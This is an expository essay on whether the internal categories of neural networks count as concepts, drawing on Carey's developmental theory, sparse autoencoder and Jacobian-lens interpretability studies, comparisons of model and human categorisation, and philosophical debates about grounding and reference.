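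These results complicate Carey's account of conceptual change, in which children replace some of the concepts they began with. A pupil who has learned to distinguish weight from density may still have the old idea of heaviness and use it when in a hurry. Tests without time pressure would not detect this, so a pupil's consistent answers at the end of a course are good evidence that a new concept has formed but weak evidence that the old one has gone.

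### Whether a child's "alive" is the adult concept

A child who says that a dog is alive but an oak is not may have the adult concept and be wrong about oaks, just as an adult who thinks that whales are fish is wrong about whales. Or the child may use "alive" to mean something else, perhaps something like "moves by itself". The child would then be right, because oaks don't move by themselves.

If the content of a concept depends on its inferential links to other concepts (its conceptual role), a child who does not connect being alive with growing and needing food has a different concept of life from an adult. But applied strictly, this standard means that every new belief produces a new concept. A gardener and a doctor would have different concepts of life, and a person would have a different one after a biology lesson than before it.

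The content of the concept might instead depend on what the word refers to in the child's community. The child would then have had the adult concept since learning to use the word as other people do. This view easily explains how the child can be mistaken about oaks, but it does not distinguish a child who lacks a fact from one who lacks a whole way of thinking about living things.

Carey's standard of incommensurability falls between these, because it allows people to change many beliefs while keeping a concept. Researchers could test this with the concept "alive" by telling children that oaks grow, take in food and die. Children who had only lacked these facts should conclude that oaks are alive and expect the same of grass, while children with a different concept could accept every fact and still say that oaks are not alive.

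Real children would probably give mixed results, and someone would then have to decide how much overlap makes two concepts the same. The same difficulty arises with the biology professors, who may have two concepts under one word, or one concept and an old habit of associating life with movement. Response times alone are not enough to tell which. Researchers who compare features in neural networks usually make a similar decision by choosing a numerical cutoff.

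### One model, several lists of features

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can train two on the activity of the same language model and check whether they find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for one layer of Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Their two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

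The researchers compared features by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two directions, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for features that point the same way and 0 for features at right angles. An algorithm paired each feature in one list with one in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. An autoencoder uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another to reconstruct activity from it, so the researchers did this pairing twice, once with each set. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

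Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features. When they trained nine, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, each had about 131,000 features and shared just 30 per cent of them.

The unshared features were harder to describe on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to groups of letters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have discovered the first feature.

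The percentages depend heavily on the settings. Longer training increased the overlap and longer lists reduced it. Some autoencoders of an older design agreed more closely, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found that over 90 per cent of features reappeared. The choice of 0.7 as the threshold could in principle affect the percentages too, although most features in the main experiment were either clearly similar to their partners or clearly different.

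Only the autoencoder's description of the language model changed between runs. The model itself stayed the same, so its concepts, if it has any, cannot have changed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Two sets of features can also differ feature by feature and still span the same space. Suppose one autoencoder has features that point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second has features that point along (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2). No feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

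In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one they studied would reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how the text was written. In artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, autoencoders could find the right subspace each time but divide it up differently.

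Someone who calls a feature "the model's concept of a legal citation" should therefore at least show that the feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from different starting weights. That still wouldn't be enough, because autoencoders of the same design all favor sparse patterns and could agree for that reason. Research on how models change during training may have the same problem, since a crosscoder also starts from random weights and a second run might divide the same changes into different features.

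### Whether separate models agree

Two language models with different weights are different learners, so comparing them is more like comparing two people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, showed models examples of descriptions paired with their words, then had them supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B produced the exact word 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24.

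The researchers recorded the internal activity that each description produced and used representational similarity analysis to compare how the model arranged the concepts after different examples. The arrangement after one example correlated at 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and the correlation was 0.97 with 24 examples. Within one model, the relations between concepts therefore settle quickly as the task becomes clear and depend little on which examples the model has seen.

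Xu and colleagues then compared 67 models. Those that supplied the right word more than 70 per cent of the time arranged the concepts in similar ways, while those that scored below 50 per cent differed from one another and from the better models. Models whose arrangement was closer to that of Llama 3 70B tended to do better on this task (a correlation of 0.87) and on other tests of language and reasoning (0.83).

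Good models may arrange concepts similarly because one arrangement is best for predicting text, or because their developers train them on much of the same text from the internet. Training several large models on collections of text with no documents in common would help separate these two explanations. The correlations do not show that the shared arrangement causes the better performance, since large models trained on more data tend to do better at most things.

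The arrangement also resembles people's. When the researchers assigned each item to the category whose average member it most resembled, the result matched people's categories, such as animals and food, for 91 per cent of items. They also used the model's activity to place items on 52 scales, such as the speed or size of animals, and the typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

Llama 3 70B did less well at predicting which of three pictured things people would choose as the odd one out. It was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People often disagree about these choices, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect model could reach only about 68 per cent. Llama 3 70B got a little over half the way from guessing to that limit, and an older method that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers got about 30 per cent of the way.

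### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2026). They compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic experiments by Rosch and others. Their analysis starts from the idea that a category saves effort by ignoring differences. Someone who remembers only that there was a bird in the garden has less to store than someone who remembers a robin, but has lost some information. The researchers measured this trade-off with a score in which lower is better:

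score = bits + β × distortion

bits = log₂(number of items) − average of log₂(size of each item's group)

distortion = average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group

The first part measures how much information the grouping preserves about which item is which, and therefore how much storage it needs. The second measures how poorly the centre of a group represents its members. The value of β sets the weight of the second part.

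For example, eight equally likely items could have positions 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14 on a line. If they are split into two groups of four, knowing an item's group gives log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. With four groups of two, it gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
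| One group of eight | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 2.75 |
| Two groups of four | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Four groups of two | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Eight separate items | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best of these groupings changes abruptly as β rises from zero. The best number of groups goes from one to two at β = 0.04, to four at about 0.44, and to eight at 4.

Shani and colleagues found each model's categories using k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of compact groups. They compared these groups with people's categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The models scored about 0.55 in the layers that matched best, so they recover the broad boundaries of human categories reasonably well. Models such as BERT, which predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it, often did better than much larger models that predict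 the next word.

OLMo-7B's categories also seemed to settle in stages. Their agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then rose slowly. The layer with the best agreement shifted from the 29th to the 23rd, and it was still shifting after the category boundaries had largely settled.

The models' groups had better combined scores than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep distinctions that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly. The score does not measure how people use their categories, so it does not establish that these distinctions help with flexible reasoning. Among 13 models, the researchers found no significant correlation between the score and results on a broad test of knowledge.

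The comparison also gives the models' groups a built-in advantage. For a given number of groups, k-means searches for the grouping with the least distortion, which is one of the two things the score penalises. Human categories such as furniture were not formed to minimise distortion in a model. If both groupings are scored by distances within the model, the k-means groups should usually score better, whatever the model has learned about furniture.

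### Why human categories can look efficient or inefficient

Other research describes human categories as close to optimal. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues studied how languages divide up colours. In their theory, a good vocabulary balances complexity (how much information words carry about what a speaker has in mind) against accuracy (how well they convey the meaning). Real colour vocabularies came close to the best possible balance. The theory also predicts that vocabularies change through sudden reorganisations, as the best grouping does in the example of eight items. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the theory to household containers and animals.

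This conflicts less than it appears to with Shani and colleagues' description of human categories. Zaslavsky and colleagues used a trade-off parameter that varied by language, whereas Shani and colleagues fixed β at 1 for their main comparison. In the example, two groups are the best choice at one value of β and a poor choice at another. A vocabulary can therefore be optimal for its own trade-off but look inefficient when evaluated at a different one.

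The best grouping also depends on the units of distance. Measuring the eight positions in units twice as large divides every distortion by four. With β still at 1, the best grouping then has two groups instead of four, even though the items are the same. The two projects also studied different behaviour. A colour vocabulary has to help a listener work out what a speaker means, while the lists from Rosch's experiments record which items people regard as furniture or fruit and how typical they are.

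In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) applied the principle to language models and found that human-like categories can emerge in some of them through the same balance, while other leading models developed simpler systems than people use. The results are consistent with Shani and colleagues' finding that some models simplify too much, but they do not support a general contrast between efficient machines and inefficient people.

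### Typical members and narrow categories

People agree that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. To see whether language models represent this, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's vectors for "robin" and "bird", and compared similarities like this one with people's typicality ratings. The correlations were weak, below 0.2 for most models that predict the next word.

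Other methods produce different results. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts. Among these, Misra and colleagues tested sentences such as "football is a sport", and Heyman and Heyman examined ChatGPT's ratings. The first two rows of the table come from Shani and colleagues.

| How researchers measured typicality | Model | Correlation with people |
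|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the input numbers for item and category | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| The same | Word2Vec, an older word model | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Tests with sentences about category membership | Several language models | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Ratings produced by the model | ChatGPT | 0.60 to 0.64 |

The models differ as well as the methods, so the table does not show how much each contributes. The input numbers represent a word before the model takes any context into account, and a large model does much of its processing after that. This cannot fully explain the low correlations, because they were generally even lower in the later layers that separated categories best. ChatGPT's ratings could also draw on text that discusses robins and penguins as examples of typical and untypical birds. The low correlations are good evidence that typicality does not correspond to distance from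 the category name in these layers, but they do not show that the models lack information about typicality.

Pedrotti and colleagues' own study concerns narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, and had eight models do the same. They then checked whether the models' answers appeared in a large collection of Italian text, and 82 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's did. Many of the rest overextended a familiar pattern, producing answers such as a geranium "with rosemary leaves" or a candelabrum with 13 arms.

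The models' examples often differed from the ones that came most readily to people. The best model, Nemo-12B, matched the top human example for 25 per cent of categories and gave 24 per cent of people's top five. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the top example can change with the scoring method even when the lists come from the same people. The example that most people mentioned was also the one that came to mind most readily in only 77 per cent of categories. A fairer upper limit for the models would be how well one group of Italians' lists match another's.

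Categories also differ widely, which the averages don't show. For dogs, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo-12B gave three of these, plus the beagle and the Siberian husky, which are also reasonable answers.

The models did better when they only had to choose between two examples. Pedrotti and colleagues took the examples of each category that people mentioned most and least readily, and tested which one a model treated as more natural in a sentence such as "A labrador is a type of dog". Guessing would favour the most readily mentioned example 50 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B favoured it 73 per cent of the time in categories for which people had given five examples or fewer, and 61 per cent in those for which they had given more than ten.

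In another test, the models saw up to ten examples and had to identify the category. They were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time for basic-level categories such as fir, but only 38 to 64 per cent for broad ones such as plant, even though there were just 12 broad categories to choose from. This resembles the basic-level advantage in people, but a model could find the answer from the names alone, because the names of narrow categories often contain the basic-level word, as "Christmas fir" does.

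### Colour, texture and shape

Some of the clearest differences between people and text-trained models concern what things look like. In Xu and colleagues' odd-one-out test, Llama 3 70B did worst when people had chosen mainly by colour or texture. When the researchers used the model's activity to predict the dimensions that best explained people's choices, the predictions were worst for colour, followed by texture and shape.

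Brain scans gave a similar result. Xu and colleagues predicted how people's brains responded to pictures, using either the model's activity or a description built from people's similarity judgements. Both worked well in the areas that respond to whole objects, but the description built from people's judgements explained more in the early visual areas, which process simple properties of an image. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. Text may mention the colour of things too rarely, or too unreliably, for anyone to learn it well from words alone.

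Three kinds of measurement agree on the direction of this gap, so the choice of statistic is unlikely to explain it. But all three compare people who saw pictures with a model that received descriptions. Someone who sees a photograph of a red car may group it with a tomato because of its color, without thinking of cars in general as red. Asking people to compare the same things by name, with no pictures, would show how much of the gap comes from their concepts and how much from the photographs.

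## Whether the internal categories of a network are concepts

The best language models group animals, foods and tools much as people do, but this doesn't establish that the models have concepts, because a sorted box of index cards could group these things the same way. Having the concept of a dog takes more than distinguishing dogs from other things, and philosophers disagree about how much more. The table applies six conditions from this debate to an imaginary feature that responds to dogs.

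| Condition | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Reliable response | The feature is active for most dogs and for little else |
| Causal use | Changing the feature changes what the network does when dogs are relevant |
| Inferential links | The network uses the feature to work out other things, such as how many legs an animal has |
| Free recombination | The feature can combine with the network's other concepts, even in unfamiliar ways |
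| Reference | The feature is about dogs, and not only about the word "dog" |
| Possible misapplication | The feature can be wrong, for example when it is active for a wolf |

Responding reliably to members of a category is the easiest condition for a feature to meet, but researchers test this only partly when they name a feature after whatever activates it most strongly. Even if its 50 strongest responses are all to dogs, the feature may not respond to most other dogs, or may respond weakly to thousands of unrelated things.

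A feature that passed both halves of the test might still have no meaning within the network. Carey points out that people who see enough meaningless checkerboard patterns form a prototype that helps them tell the patterns apart. The same mechanism forms prototypes of faces and dogs, so she thinks it cannot be what gives a representation its meaning.

### What a model can report and reason with

To test causal use, researchers have to change a feature and see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions in a model's activity that make it more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the last layer, and averaged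 the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in last layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a table of numbers, and multiplying the model's output weights by it gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging picks out directions that generally make the model more likely to produce "dog", rather than ones that led to "dog" in a single sentence. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form together.

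The lens lets researchers swap one concept for another. In an invented example with three units, "dog" points along (1, 0, 0) and "cat" along (0, 1, 0). If the activity is (3, 0.5, 2), the swap changes it to (0.5, 3, 2). The third number, which could represent anything else, stays the same.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this with 14 kinds of things, including animals. They also recorded the model's activity for each concept in a different way, and found that only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation was in the J-space. Swapping this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. This agrees with Bernas and colleagues' finding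 that much of a layer's activity has little effect on a model's output.

The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so the link with reporting is partly built into the method. The results on inference are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

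Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This is good evidence that the model uses "spider" as a step in reaching the answer. The other possibility was that the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

Some information affects a model's behaviour without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and the swap affects only some of the ways it uses that information.

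This resembles Mandler's distinction between perceptual categories and concepts. A model might use information about dogs to choose the next word without being able to report it or reason with it. But Mandler counts only what can enter conscious thought as a concept, and these experiments do not establish that anything in a model can. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, a question that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take up in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

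### Combining a concept with others

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Fido is hungry must also be able to think that Fido is old, if they have the concept of being old, and that Rex is hungry, if they can think about Rex. Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that Fido is a prime number.

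Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar by using one concept in several questions. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, using the same swap each time. All three answers changed, as they should if the model represents China in a form that it can combine with different questions. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

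A success rate of 40 to 53 per cent falls well short of Evans's standard, but some of the failures may be due to the lens rather than the model. Most occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may represent a number in a way that the direction for its name does not capture, so a failed swap does not prove that the model cannot combine the concept with others.

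The successes also have limits. The facts about China were probably in the model's training data, but Evans's condition covers any thought the person could form, including new ones. The made-up properties that Rodriguez and colleagues used are a better test of new thoughts. The lens also does not show how concepts fit together. If it shows "dog", "cat" and "chase", a researcher cannot tell which animal is chasing the other, and a thinker who could not tell this would fail Evans's test.

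By a strict version of this standard, infants may have no concepts. The philosopher Christopher Gauker argues that a child has the concept of an object only if the child can think "that is an object", which requires a sentence-like format. Carey disagrees, and thinks that even a picture-like symbol can be a concept if it has the right causal links to things and the right role in inference. On her view, a network's features do not have to resemble words to be concepts, but a feature that only detects dogs would not be one.

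### Whether relations are enough

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend the idea that conceptual role can supply much of a concept's meaning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes something the concept of a dog is mainly its relations to other concepts, such as animal, pet and barking.
2. A concept can have meaning without referring to anything, as the concept of a unicorn does.
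3. Training on text can give a model's internal states many of the same relations.
4. A model trained only on text can therefore have some of the meaning that people's concepts have.

The third premise has good support. Xu and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 70B was simply looking up descriptions. They paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked the model to name the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word despite the misleading example.

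Text can also teach a model how colours relate to one another. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was given some colour names paired with numerical codes for red, green and blue light. It then produced fairly accurate codes for other names. This is compatible with Llama's poor performance when people grouped pictures by colour. A model can learn that orange is between red and yellow without learning what colour most people imagine when they think of a particular tool.

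*Why Concepts Are (Probably) Vectors* (2024), by Piantadosi and a larger group of colleagues, extended the argument. A vector is a list of numbers, such as the activity of a network's units. Distances between vectors can represent similarity, which is hard to represent with definitions. Vectors can also represent structured thoughts, although critics have long objected that they cannot. Some ways of combining vectors preserve the difference between a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. For example, let "dog" be (1, 1, −1, −1) and the role of chaser be (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying them number by number gives (1, −1, −1, 1), a vector for "dog as chaser". Multiplying this by the chaser vector again gives back "dog".

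The example shows that vectors can represent who is chasing whom, but not that trained language models represent it this way. The proposal also concerns the format of concepts, and a prototype of checkerboard patterns could be a vector too, so we cannot use the proposal to decide whether a particular vector is a concept.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object to the first premise because indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, and something has to connect one of them to the actual world. For example, if someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a description of a town, all the relations might still fit together. Supporters of Piantadosi and Hill could reply that dogs differ from cats in thousands of ways, so most concepts could not be swapped like this. But this reply would not distinguish a detailed description of a real town from an equally detailed description of a fictional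 one.

### How a vector could refer to dogs

The problem is older than language models. In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the idea in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and eventually sends convincing replies about coconuts, although it knows nothing about coconuts themselves.

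Coelho Mollo and Millière think part of the disagreement comes from using "grounding" for five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs themselves |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements, such as a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | Other representations, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
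| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They argue that only the first solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them came to be about the world. This is true even when one of the representations is a mental image, so adding a camera to a language model would not be enough.

To refer to dogs, a state must carry information about them that the system uses. Smoke carries information about fire, but it does not represent fire unless something uses it that way. The state must also have acquired the function of carrying that information, through evolution or learning. This second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Some cells in the visual cortex represent edges because natural selection favoured cells that detected them. If such a cell responds when no edge is present, it has failed to perform its function.

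The second condition also helps to decide whether a feature's response to a wolf is an error. A feature that is active for dogs and some wolves might represent dogs and respond to wolves by mistake, or it might correctly represent a category that includes both. Its pattern of responses is the same either way. But if training strengthened the feature because it helped to identify dogs, and penalised the network for calling wolves dogs, then its response to a wolf is an error.

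A model trained only on text has never encountered a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that text still carries information about dogs, because the people who wrote it had encountered them. To show that indirect contact need not rule out reference, they imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would have no direct contact with the world either, yet it would have a great deal of information about it. They conclude that this network differs from a language model in how much information it receives, not in whether it has direct access to the world.

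It is harder to determine what function training gives a feature. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If many websites claim that dogs see only in black and white, pretraining rewards the model for predicting that false claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore put more weight on later training with human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Someone who knows that dogs can see blue and yellow will mark the claim as wrong, so the feedback depends on facts about dogs as well as on text.

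However, a judge who believes the myth will reward an answer that repeats it. Human feedback could therefore give a feature the function of producing answers that people accept rather than that of carrying accurate information about dogs. How far it does either depends on how often the judges are right and whether they check. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later post that language models now handle more kinds of input and use tools more often. Training a model to complete tasks with tools could make success depend on the world without anyone judging the answers.

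Interpretability research offers more evidence on whether a model can detect a mistake than on whether its features refer. Gurnee and colleagues started a model's answer with a factual error, such as the wrong capital for a country. Words such as "false" and "although" often appeared in the lens, and the model defended errors like this only 3 per cent of the time. It had apparently compared the statement with other information it had learned. But this shows a conflict between representations, and someone with consistent false beliefs about dogs would be wrong without any such conflict.

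### Two halves of Carey's account

In Carey's two-factor view, the content of a symbol depends both on its causal connections to the things it represents (reference) and on some aspects of how the mind uses it (conceptual role). A network can have either factor without much of the other.

Vision networks are strong on the causal side. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner defends them as models of how a mind could abstract general categories from experience. John Locke puzzled over how we can have a general idea of a triangle, which must cover triangles of every shape without having any particular shape itself. Buckner argues that a deep network can solve such problems in stages. Early layers detect simple patterns, and later layers combine them while ignoring irrelevant differences, such as where an ear is in the picture. After enough stages, very different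 pictures of dogs produce similar activity, although nobody gave the network a definition of a dog.

Nativists can reply that the network's architecture already contains assumptions, but Buckner accepts these as long as they are general and not specific to dogs. His account is plausible for recognition, though a network that relies more on texture than on shape may not abstract the same features a child does. A network that only classifies photographs also has few inferential links. Pictures of dogs directly shaped its dog feature, but the network cannot use that feature to infer that a dog needs food.

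Text-trained models have the opposite weakness, since they have many inferential links but only an indirect connection to dogs. Many human concepts also depend on indirect connections. Someone who has only read about wombats can still think about them, because the writers had contact with wombats. Sceptics can answer that this reader can connect the description to other animals they have seen, whereas a text-trained model has no directly acquired concepts to build on. On Carey's view, models trained on both pictures and text are better candidates for having concepts, provided that the two kinds of learning connect. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that they do in Sonnet 4.5, where the lens showed that the model had recognised a picture of a face.

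### Inherited or formed by the model

Some sceptics accept that language models reproduce human categories but deny that the models have concepts of their own. They argue that the training text reflects its writers' concepts, so any system that predicts the text well will reproduce human categories, whether or not it understands them. They therefore take a close match with those categories as evidence about the writers rather than the model.

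The argument is a good reason not to treat similarity alone as proof of a concept. It is less convincing as a reason to deny that models have concepts, because children also inherit concepts from other people. A child who learns to count, for example, learns a list of words that earlier generations invented. The important question is what the learner can then do with the concept, and the spider experiment tests this more directly than a comparison of categories does.

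Models can also form some groups that no writer named, as they did with the things Sobotka and colleagues made up. But the researchers had designed the pattern of shared properties, so the models found these groups in the text and did not invent a new way to classify things.

### Three questions with different answers

People who ask whether a network has concepts may be asking whether it has any concepts at all, whether it has the same concepts as people, or whether it acquired its concepts as children do. These three questions can have different answers, even when they are asked about a person.

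| Learner | Has a concept? | The usual adult one? | Acquired as young children typically do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who does not distinguish weight from density | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adult who has only read about wombats | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Vision network that sorts dogs by fur texture | Doubtful, with so few inferential links | No | Partly, if it learned from a child's video |
| Text-trained model that reasons well about dogs | Yes if conceptual role is enough; disputed if reference is required | Partly | No |

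The evidence best supports counting the internal categories of large language models as concepts if concepts require only causal use and inferential links. If concepts must also refer to things, the answer also depends on whether learning from other people's descriptions is enough for reference. Measurements of a model's activity cannot settle that alone.

The second question is harder to answer with the Jacobian lens, because the lens labels every direction with a token from the vocabulary. If a model had a concept that people have no word for, the lens might show a scattering of loosely related words or nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues found readouts that they could not interpret, which might be noise or concepts of this kind. Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that the model's spider concept supports an inference that people also make. To show that it is the same concept as people's,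 researchers would have to test many other inferences, including ones that people reject.

The third question has the clearest answer for models trained only on text, since they learn from far more words than any child hears and never see a dog. Parts of the process might still be similar. Infants can tell cats from dogs long before they use the difference in their inferences. Gurnee and colleagues do not know when the J-space emerges during pretraining, or whether it emerges gradually. Repeating their swaps on saved checkpoints would show whether a model can reason with "dog" as soon as a probe can detect it, or only later, as in infants.
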